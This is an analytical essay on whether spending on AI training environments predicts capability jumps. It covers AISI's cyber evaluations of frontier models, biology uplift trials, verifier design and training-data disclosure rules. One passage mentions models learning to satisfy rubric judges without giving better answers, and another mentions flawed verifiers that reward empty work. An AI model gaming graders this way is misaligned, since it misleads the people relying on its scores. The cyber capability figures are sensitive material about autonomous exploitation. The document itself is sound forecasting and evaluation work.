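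According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. When any single model was left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

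Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well. If the horizon had grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at the February rate, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that AISI estimates at more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend line, but that can't explain a gap this large.

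AISI can't measure the full size of the jump because its longest task takes 12 hours and very few of its tasks are nearly that long. It also doesn't know whether the two models are a one-off break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one.

Some of the rise was general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. But cyber skill seems to have risen further above its trend than software engineering did. AISI calculates from METR's data that the software time horizon doubled every 4.2 months before Mythos Preview, and including the model only shortens that to 4.0. This is weak evidence, because one model can't move a fitted trend very far. Even so, cyber is at least as good a candidate for a domain spike as mathematics.

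AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, including "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in six of ten attempts, and finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them, so the results don't show that it could attack a well-defended organisation.

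All-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate this jump, as it did in the ten-step example. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would finish 3% of attempts, compared with 27% at 96% reliability per step and 52% at 98%. Real steps aren't independent, but part of the jump could still come from a small general gain in reliability.

The newer version of Mythos Preview is a problem for any tracker that uses product launches to date gains in ability. AISI points out that its estimates can change as much with a later iteration of the same model as with a new release.

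### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about the cause

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cybersecurity abilities, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. On a test using flaws already fixed in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

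The word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training in cyberattack skills. A model that learns to repair crashes in low-level software gains much of the knowledge an attacker needs, whatever the developer calls the coding environments it trains in. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what was in the training mix.

GPT-5.5 offers some indirect support for Anthropic's account. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* notes that sceptics of the Mythos announcement pointed to GPT-5.5, which is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. General progress would lead two companies to reach similar levels at about the same time, but so would buying environments from the same vendors.

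OpenAI's explanation changed over the winter. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025) attributes jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity to general improvements. It reports three successive jumps on one of the company's core security tests, each with a new coding model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* gives success rates of 27% in August 2025 and 76% by November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

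In February 2026, OpenAI announced the first model it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) compares it with the previous model on several tests, which gives a rough idea of what the direct training added.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag security challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | 10.2 |
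| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 13.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 26.5 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 5.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (bug fixing) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.4 |

Security improved, but command-line work improved slightly more and computer use far more. The direct training may have helped with finding weaknesses in ways that these challenges don't measure, but an outsider couldn't tell from these results that security had just received special training. The rise from 27% to 76% came earlier, and OpenAI credited gains like it to general progress.

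The 76% score for November and the 67.4% score for December's supposedly stronger model almost certainly come from different versions or setups of the test. Combining them into one series would show a decline during a boom.

OpenAI has been less specific about its later models. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's safety policy. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI does not say what caused the gains.

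Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of cyberattack skill. The model might have seen the software flaws used in the test during training, so OpenAI built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. As happened with AISI's tests, models are nearing the maximum score on cyber tests, which will make future spikes harder to measure.

### Security environments were on sale first

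By November 2025, someone watching vendors could have known that AI developers were buying RL environments for security skills. That month, SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem* (2025) reported that Bugcrowd, which runs a security-testing platform, had bought Mayhem Security, a company that automates finding and fixing software flaws. Bugcrowd listed RL environments for builders of large language models among Mayhem's existing products.

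The announcement came three months before GPT-5.3-Codex and five months before Mythos Preview. But it mentioned the environments in only half a sentence, with no customers, prices or quantities, and few people following AI would have read about a security company's acquisitions. Two months later, Kourabi and Patel's examples of specialised environments were for chip design, accounting and medical records.

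A proper launch followed on 21 May 2026, when Bugcrowd (2026) announced hundreds of thousands of environments for finding, exploiting and fixing real flaws in open-source software. Bugcrowd said "leading LLM providers" were already using them but didn't name any. By then Mythos Preview had been public for six weeks.

A tracker that counted the November announcement as a warning would record a success for Mythos Preview, with a lead time of five months. If Anthropic's account is right, that success would be a coincidence. The same announcement came too late to warn of OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%, since much or all of it had already happened.

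Developers can also build these environments without a vendor. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes RL training on security tasks in which the model has to reproduce a known flaw. The public collection OSS-Fuzz provides tens of thousands of cases that people have confirmed, far more than exist for any other kind of security task. Most of Xiaomi's difficulty was with the verifier, which checks the model's work. Existing checks sometimes rejected correct work or gave different results after unrelated edits to the software, and either error would teach the model the wrong thing.

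Once the verifier works, finding this kind of flaw meets most of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bug reports produced with Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and every one described a real bug. A ranking of domains by how easy they are to train would therefore have put this part of security near the top, though it wouldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

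### When a dangerous skill comes from a harmless purchase

If Anthropic's explanation is correct, spending on environments failed as an indicator in the domain where a warning mattered most. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that make the model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. Anthropic's purchases could therefore all have been for ordinary software work, and someone tracking orders of security environments could have seen every invoice and found nothing unusual.

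The best reply is that the tracker should have counted a large share of coding spending toward cyberattack skill, as the spillover example did for data analysis. Coding was the biggest category of spending throughout 2025, so cyberattack skill would have ranked near the top all year. A government that acted on this ranking would have prepared in time.

This reply explains why cyber skill rose, but it does little to predict when. A tracker that treated coding's lead in investment as a sign of coming gains in security skill would have warned in every period, so it would have been no more useful than a constant warning that AI might get good at hacking.

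An unexpected rise in spending would be a better signal. The strongest evidence for the indicator in this domain is the September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending a billion dollars on environments, about seven months before Mythos Preview. However, that sum covered environments of every kind, so the report would have supported a forecast of jumps in coding, computer use and office work as much as in hacking.

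Software ability was probably a better guide to progress in hacking than spending on software environments. AISI describes software engineering as a broader skillset related to cyber, and the time horizons for the two had been doubling at similar rates, every 4.2 months for software and every 4.7 for cyber. Someone who followed METR's public results could have forecast rapid progress in hacking without knowing about any contracts. Spending data would have added something only if it had predicted the part of the April jump that went beyond both trends, and nothing public before April did that.

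### When nobody announces the training

Developers might also train directly on a sensitive skill without disclosing it. They have more reason to keep quiet about security or biology than about spreadsheets, because the news could alarm regulators as well as inform rivals. OpenAI disclosed its direct training on vulnerabilities on the day it released the model, so the disclosure gave no advance warning. Xiaomi described its security training in the paper on the finished model.

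But outsiders may not need to know about the training if they can find out about the ability. Several developers have safety policies that commit them to testing for particular dangerous skills, whatever caused them. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber ability, one below Critical. Seven weeks later, as a precaution, it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first model with that classification. On 7 August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and three and a half weeks later, before the release, it confirmed that Astra was.

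Government testers can also get early access to models. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its general deployment and could compare it with earlier models on the same tasks. Finance has no comparable series of results. Cyberattack skill may be one of the few areas where the public record of what models can do is better than the record of what developers paid for.

These disclosures can replace spending data only over short periods. They gave three to seven weeks' notice, and a defender replacing old software across a hospital system needs much longer. They also depend on developers keeping their promises and on the thresholds being sensible. A developer with no such policy could train on public security data and release the result without notice.

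### When the verifier is a laboratory

The main difference between biology and security is that answers in biology are harder to check. A program can check within seconds whether code passes its tests. Checking whether a proposed change to a laboratory procedure works may require someone to carry out the procedure, and many biological experiments take days.

Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 per experiment, checking 64 attempts at one task, the group size in Mechanize's calculation, would cost $32,000, about 67 times the $480 that Mechanize estimated for the computing. The small academic run on coding tasks described earlier used 10,240 attempts, which would need $5.1 million of experiments at the same price. If each of its 80 training steps also had to wait three days for results, the run would take about eight months.

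Slow results also waste computing, because expensive chips sit idle until the results arrive. Developers can let training continue while the slowest attempts finish, and Kourabi and Patel cite work in which this doubled the number of updates in the same time. This helps when attempts take hours, but much less when they involve cells that need a week to grow.

Developers have several ways to avoid the laboratory:

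- They can score the steps of an experiment, or the plan for it, against an expert rubric. OpenAI's FrontierScience test already grades open-ended research this way. The risk is the one found with medical rubrics, where models learned to satisfy the judge without giving better answers.
- They can train on results that already exist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 samples in a public database. Published papers are less reliable, since they often disagree even on basic questions.
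- They can use simulators first and reserve real experiments for the most promising ideas. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to build an AI scientist, plans to work this way.

Each of these makes training cheaper, but only by replacing the real outcome with an approximation or limiting the model to questions scientists have already answered.

### What developers were funding in biology

Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's growing biology programme focused on the later stages of drug development, where much of the work is documentation for trials and approval. Anthropic's product Claude for Life Sciences connects Claude to databases and programs that biologists already use.

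OpenAI was aiming at early discovery. It had demonstrated GPT-5 proposing changes to a laboratory procedure, receiving the results and trying again without a person directing it. The company set up basic robotic equipment to run the experiments.

OpenAI's programme is closer than Anthropic's to the skill that worries evaluators, because a model that can improve a laboratory procedure for a drug researcher could do the same for someone who intends harm. A tracker that recorded only "biology spending" would miss this difference, and might even rank Anthropic's paperwork above OpenAI's experiments if the paperwork cost more.

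Kourabi and Patel point out that ordinary labelling firms like Mercor can't supply this kind of practice because they lack the equipment and machine learning staff to produce large amounts of biological data. The two expect companies such as Medra to supply it instead. Medra is building a robotic laboratory and intends to sell its results to model developers.

This could make biology easier to monitor than coding, because a laboratory with hundreds of robots needs a building, suppliers and specialised staff. Practical laboratory skill also seems less likely than hacking skill to appear as a by-product of training on code. If so, spending on biology should predict biology skill better than spending on security predicted hacking skill.

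However, a model may not need a laboratory to learn the dangerous biology skills. It could help a novice mostly by explaining published methods and working out why an attempt failed. It could learn much of that from existing text, or from questions and rubrics written by a few experts, and neither would require a robot or a large contract.

### The evidence on biological uplift

Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much a model's help improves people's performance. The most direct measurement comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial in which novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks using either language models or only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series.

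This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but provides little evidence about later ones, because the trial tested models from before GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview and Astra. No comparable trial has tested 2026 models. Such trials need a laboratory, supervisors and weeks of participants' time, so slow laboratory work holds back measurement as well as training.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic sells the model, and its judgement doesn't provide a score that can be compared with an earlier model's.

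One trial and a set of yes-or-no judgements can't show a trend, so if developers tripled their spending on biology next year, nobody could yet test whether the increase had predicted a gain in capability. Repeating the Hong trial each year on the same tasks with that year's models would provide the trend data. Each repeat should also retest the older models in the laboratory, because the new group of novices may be better or worse than the last.

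## What outsiders can see of environment spending, and how to track it

Biology has too few test scores to show a trend. In most other domains, spending is harder to see than ability, because developers don't publish what they pay to train models in each field and much of the work involves no company that would announce it.

### What hides the spending

Developers pay several times more for exclusive tasks, partly to keep their training plans private, so the purchases they value most are the hardest for outsiders to find. Vendors have an incentive to publicize their non-exclusive products. ChinaTalk points out that selling a finished product to another customer costs almost nothing and that the product soon loses value, so vendors want to sell it widely and quickly.

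Determined investigators can sometimes identify the buyers. ChinaTalk estimated that American companies are selling Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars of training data, and found at least nine sellers. Its evidence included a source inside a Chinese developer and data showing that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. But the estimate covers more than environments and isn't broken down by field.

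In-house work leaves even fewer traces, mainly job adverts. Partnerships with software companies are easier to notice. Barber and Denain mention OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Outsiders can learn the field and date from such an announcement, but not how much money is involved, and the partner may be contributing its own software and knowledge instead of selling tasks.

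Developers can also get training data from their own users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes a change Anthropic made to its Claude.ai privacy policy in August 2025. From 25 September, Anthropic could train on users' conversations unless they opted out, whereas previously they had to opt in. The policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic turns conversations into RL tasks, but a developer that did so would get practice material without buying it, mostly in fields where it already had many users.

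### Environments that AI builds

AI models can now do much of the work of building environments, and this may become the biggest obstacle to tracking spending. Tencent's pipeline for *UI-Mate* starts with a written instruction for an office task. A language model identifies the files the task needs and writes code that creates them or copies real documents from a collection. The pipeline then sets up the operating system and applications.

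For RL, one AI agent prepares the starting state and a finished example. A separate agent writes the verifier from the task description, without seeing how the first agent reached the finished state. The team keeps the task only if

R(starting state) = 0 and R(finished state) = 1

where R is the verifier's score. If the starting state scored 1, a model could earn the reward by doing nothing. If the finished state scored 0, the verifier would be rejecting correct work.

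A verifier can pass this check and still be flawed. Suppose the task is to export a sales report to a folder as a PDF, and the verifier checks only that the folder contains a PDF. It scores the empty folder 0 and the finished one 1, but it would also give a blank PDF a 1. Tencent's team therefore runs two more tests. It changes the finished state into a plausible but wrong one, which the verifier should reject, and it completes the task in a different legitimate way, which the verifier should accept. Tasks that fail are repaired a limited number of times, and each repaired version has to pass all the checks again.

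The pipeline doesn't remove the need for people. To balance its bias towards easy tasks, the team also recorded people doing real work.

Einsia AI (2026) announced a similar project for robotics. Coding agents turned videos of robots into 10,807 simulated tasks, each with a reference solution and a verifier. Another agent rejected flawed simulations, such as those in which objects passed through each other. After further training on about 17,000 recorded attempts, a model's success rate on 500 new tasks rose from 0.8% to 21.2%. These figures come from a press release, but they suggest that a small group can now produce thousands of environments in a field without a large budget.

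If the cost of making a task falls, spending and practice can move in opposite directions:

number of tasks = budget ÷ cost per task

Tracking only spending would miss gains from cheaper or better ways of making environments. If a developer cuts its budget by 20% while the cost per task falls by 60%, it gets 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 times as many tasks. Greenblatt suggests in a Redwood Research essay that better methods of making environments might drive most of the improvement in their quality, more than extra spending does. As tasks get cheaper, the computing needed to train on them becomes the main limit, and developers don't publish how much computing they use in each domain either.

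### Public signs and their delays

Funding news tends to come after the spending, as it did for Halluminate. Its chief executive told Shao that the revenue he reported with the October round came from work customers had already received and paid for.

Another vendor, Arcfront, may have been selling environments for months before outsiders knew. CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh Launches AI Startup Arcfront* (2026) reports that its founder unveiled the company on 20 November 2026 and claimed more than 1,000 environments. He also claimed that four of the five leading AI developers had become customers in less than a year. One of Arcfront's first fields is cybersecurity, where early notice would matter most.

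Acquisitions are late for a similar reason, since buyers usually want to see that a vendor has customers.

Recruitment is probably the earliest sign, because experts have to write the tasks before a model can train on them. Kourabi and Patel describe engagements of at least three months, so an advert for accountants could appear a few months before training starts. But experts are also hired to write tests and example answers, and a labelling firm's advert rarely names the developer it is hiring for.

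Prime Intellect's Environments Hub has much better dates. It is a package registry, a public software library that lists each environment separately with its own versions, so anyone can count what people add in each field. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 environments and tests after two months, of which the company had reviewed over 80. They included browser, legal and finance tasks. Bounties ranged from $100 for simple jobs to more than $5,000 for complex ones.

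However, the Hub reflects Prime Intellect's priorities. The company chose its first bounties to help build its own open model, INTELLECT-3, for coding and agent work. The Decoder describes the Hub as an alternative to the private environments of the big developers, so a rise in finance bounties wouldn't show that OpenAI or Google was buying finance tasks. Many bounties also pay people to recreate existing benchmarks, so they appear later than the research they copy.

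Counts of academic papers don't measure purchases either. Luo and colleagues sorted a large body of research on environments by field, which helps track researchers' interests.

Developers' own documents usually come too late to help forecasters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes what the model can do in cybersecurity, which is useful to defenders, but it is dated 3 September, the day the model's release began.

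| Sign | Likely timing | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts for experts | some months before training | often hides the client and the purpose |
| Vendor's benchmark | before training on the failures it reveals | advertises the vendor's products |
| Open collections | varies, with exact dates | follows sponsors' and volunteers' interests |
| Funding rounds | months after early orders | favours companies that need investors |
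| Acquisitions | after a vendor has proved itself | reflects the buyer's business plans |
| System cards and safety reports | at release, or weeks before | says little about training |

### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of that summary. The template covers every stage of training, including RL, but has no field for environments, verifiers, spending or the kinds of work a developer trained its model to do.

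Environments that a developer buys would probably count as private data from third parties. Developers have to name those datasets only if their use is already publicly known, and can otherwise describe them in general terms. A separate section covers data that the developer paid people to label and "human generated data through reinforcement learning", and it requires only a short description. The section on synthetic data concerns training on another model's output, so it may not cover a pipeline like Tencent's, in which AI builds the task and the model learns from its own attempts.

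Developers also report the size of their training data on the form, but only in very broad ranges. For text, the top range is more than 10 trillion tokens. A set of 100,000 tasks with 2,000 tokens of instructions each would total 200 million tokens, or 0.002% of 10 trillion, so a developer could multiply its finance tasks by ten without changing its answer.

The European Commission deliberately protects details of how developers select data and train models, because it has to balance openness against trade secrets. It wrote the form mainly to help copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data, not to forecast AI ability.

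The summary's timing also limits its use as an early sign, because a developer doesn't have to publish it until it releases the model in the EU. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the release began, and OpenAI states that it also applies to later releases in the model's lifecycle. If that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, the November upgrade needed a new summary only if OpenAI had added data that called for an update. The EU rules ask for such updates every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

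Even the required information is often missing. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries from A+ to F. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL wrote in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most summaries contained little anyone could act on. By December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

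Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is typical. It confirms that the company licensed data commercially and mentions mathematical data among its public sources. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Anthropic describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic's separate notice about model training mentions buying datasets from third parties, but only as a category.

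California's Training Data Transparency Act, which requires a "high-level summary", reveals no more. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first submissions from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. A developer could comply fully with either law without revealing that it had spent heavily on environments for finance or hacking.

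### A tracker with one row per domain

Someone tracking this spending from outside would have to combine weak signs and record dates carefully. The record can be a table with a row for each domain and an entry for each new piece of evidence.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Dates | when the purchase or project happened, if known, and when it became public |
| Companies | buyer, seller and whether the deal is exclusive |
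| Size | money, number of tasks and variety of tasks, as ranges |
| Purpose | RL, examples to imitate, or testing |
| Scope | the domain alone, or several domains together |
| Source | who made the claim and what they stand to gain |
| Ability | test, version, scoring method and setup |
| Forecast | the score expected from the trend alone, written down before the result |
| Outcome | whether a spike followed within the warning period |

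The two dates matter most, since only the second can show whether outsiders had any warning.

The tracker also needs a rule that its operators don't change after seeing the results. One possible version has four parts:

- **Warning:** someone reports a sum of money or a number of leading customers for training in that domain alone, and an unrelated company has invested in the same domain within the previous six months.
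- **Confirmation:** the warning stays provisional until someone with nothing to sell confirms that developers are paying.
- **Period:** the warning lasts nine months from the date when the evidence became public.
- **Spike:** scores on a test that the vendor didn't write run at least six months ahead of the domain's own trend, and the lead is larger than the whole field's over the same period.

The rule doesn't count falls in spending, because demand for mathematics tasks fell before ability rose. Nine months is long enough for one or two model releases, but short enough that ordinary progress won't make every warning correct.

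The trend forecast needs as much care as the warning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past results, compared how well each predicted data it hadn't seen, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A tracker could choose its baseline for each domain in the same way. If it instead fitted a straight line to accelerating scores, almost every period would look like a jump, and the tracker would wrongly credit the spending data with predicting ordinary acceleration.

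### Finance as a worked example

These are the main public entries for finance up to November 2026.

| Public date | Entry | Effect under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Prime Intellect lists legal and finance tasks on its Hub | none, since it isn't evidence of developers' orders |
| January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel report that developers pay finance professionals, doctors and lawyers | none, since it covers several fields and gives no sum |
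| March 2026 | Deeptune raises $43 million; its fields include accounting | counts as investment |
| July 2026 | Mercor buys Deeptune | counts as investment |
| August 2026 | Halluminate's benchmark shows a best score of 51% | none yet, but identifies skills that it may target next |
| October 2026 | Halluminate claims four of the top five American developers of closed models as customers | **provisional warning** |
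| October 2026 | Plato raises $16 million; its fields include finance and accounting | supports the warning |
| November 2026 | Arcfront says it is developing finance tests | none, since it has announced no finance sales |

The warning runs from 1 October 2026 to 1 July 2027. It remains provisional because the customer count comes from Halluminate's chief executive, who is also the source for the claim that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested.

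Finance Agent is the obvious test, since Vals AI runs it independently and publishes regular results. But its history is very short. On the S-shaped scale, the best score on version 2 rose by about 0.10 units a month between August and October. Starting from November's best score on version 2.1, 69.47%, the forecasts are:

| Assumed pace | Forecast for 1 July 2027 | Score needed for a spike |
|---|---|---|
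| same as August to October | 83% | 90% |
| half as fast | 77% | 82% |

A score of 85% would therefore count as a spike under one assumption but not the other. The faster pace may also be misleading, because the models that raised scores in the autumn could already have trained on the purchased tasks. A baseline that includes the effect of the purchases would make any spike look smaller.

The best remedy is to build a longer trend from models already tested. The version 2.1 leaderboard has more than 30 models, so a tracker could order them by release date and use those from before the warning to choose the curve. BankerToolBench has only one set of results so far, but it could serve as a check if its makers tested older and newer models with the same scoring.

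The finance entries were public before this rule existed, so they can illustrate it but can't test it. A fair test would apply the same rule to every domain from now on and publish the warnings that turn out to be wrong.

### Vendors exaggerate and developers conceal

Vendors benefit from looking busy, especially when they are raising money, and developers benefit from hiding their plans, so a tracker that relies on what they disclose could be badly wrong.

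Revenue claims can show growth even when they are exaggerated. If a vendor always claims twice its real revenue, a rise in its claims from $10 million to $30 million still means that revenue tripled. But companies have the strongest reason to exaggerate during funding rounds, when most of the figures appear. "Customer" can also mean anything from a small trial to a contract worth millions. Halluminate and Arcfront each claim four of five leading developers as customers. They may not mean the same five, but if they do and both claims are true, at least three developers buy from both.

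The two biases affect different fields, so they don't cancel out. Exaggeration makes fields with many start-ups, such as finance and office work, look busier than they are, while concealment hides fields where developers do the work themselves, such as AI research, or have reasons to be discreet, such as hacking and biology. The tracker would therefore tend to give false alarms about finance and office skills and miss the skills that worry safety evaluators most. A lack of public information about investment in a field is very weak evidence that developers aren't investing in it.

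It would help to record each source's past accuracy and give less weight to vendors whose claims repeatedly turn out to be inflated once a buyer, a court case or an investigation reveals the real numbers. The requirement for an unrelated company also makes it harder for one vendor to trigger a warning, though vendors would probably time their announcements to influence any well-known tracker.

Confidential reporting would work better. Every six months, developers could tell a regulator or a government testing body what share of their RL tasks came from each domain, in ranges as broad as those the EU already uses for data size. The regulator could see a sudden shift before the next release and publish only combined figures. It would also count generated and in-house tasks as well as purchased ones. Developers would object that even this exposes their strategy, but they could keep exclusive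 contracts secret. The European Commission could add such a question when it reviews its data reporting form, which it plans to do as technology and markets change. However, the form is currently meant to protect legal rights, and its answers are public.

### What a warning could justify

Whether to act on a warning depends on what the action costs and what it would be worth if a spike came. Acting makes sense when

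probability of a spike × benefit of being prepared > cost of preparing

In the earlier invented example, the chance of a spike was about 8% without a warning and 50% with one. An action that costs less than 8% of its benefit in a spike is worth taking with or without a warning. One that costs more than 50% isn't worth taking even after a warning. The tracker is useful only for actions whose cost falls between those two levels.

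Building a harder test could be a good response to a warning. Having bankers do every BankerToolBench task once would take about 500 hours, or $45,000 at $90 an hour. If writing and checking the tasks cost ten times as much, the total would be about $500,000. If a financial regulator valued having the test ready before the next model at $2 million, the cost would be 25% of the benefit, so the regulator should build the test only after a warning.

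The evaluators should run the new test on older models straight away. They should also keep most of the tasks private, because vendors may otherwise build practice versions of them. In a dangerous field, a government testing body could use a provisional warning as a reason to ask developers what they are training on and to arrange early access to the next model.

Even a correct warning shows only that scores in a domain are likely to rise faster than usual. Blocking a release, restricting a company or telling accountants that AI is about to replace them would require evidence from the model itself. A bank that received the finance warning in October 2026 could reasonably have set aside staff to test new models on its own work, but the warning wouldn't have justified cutting its analysts.
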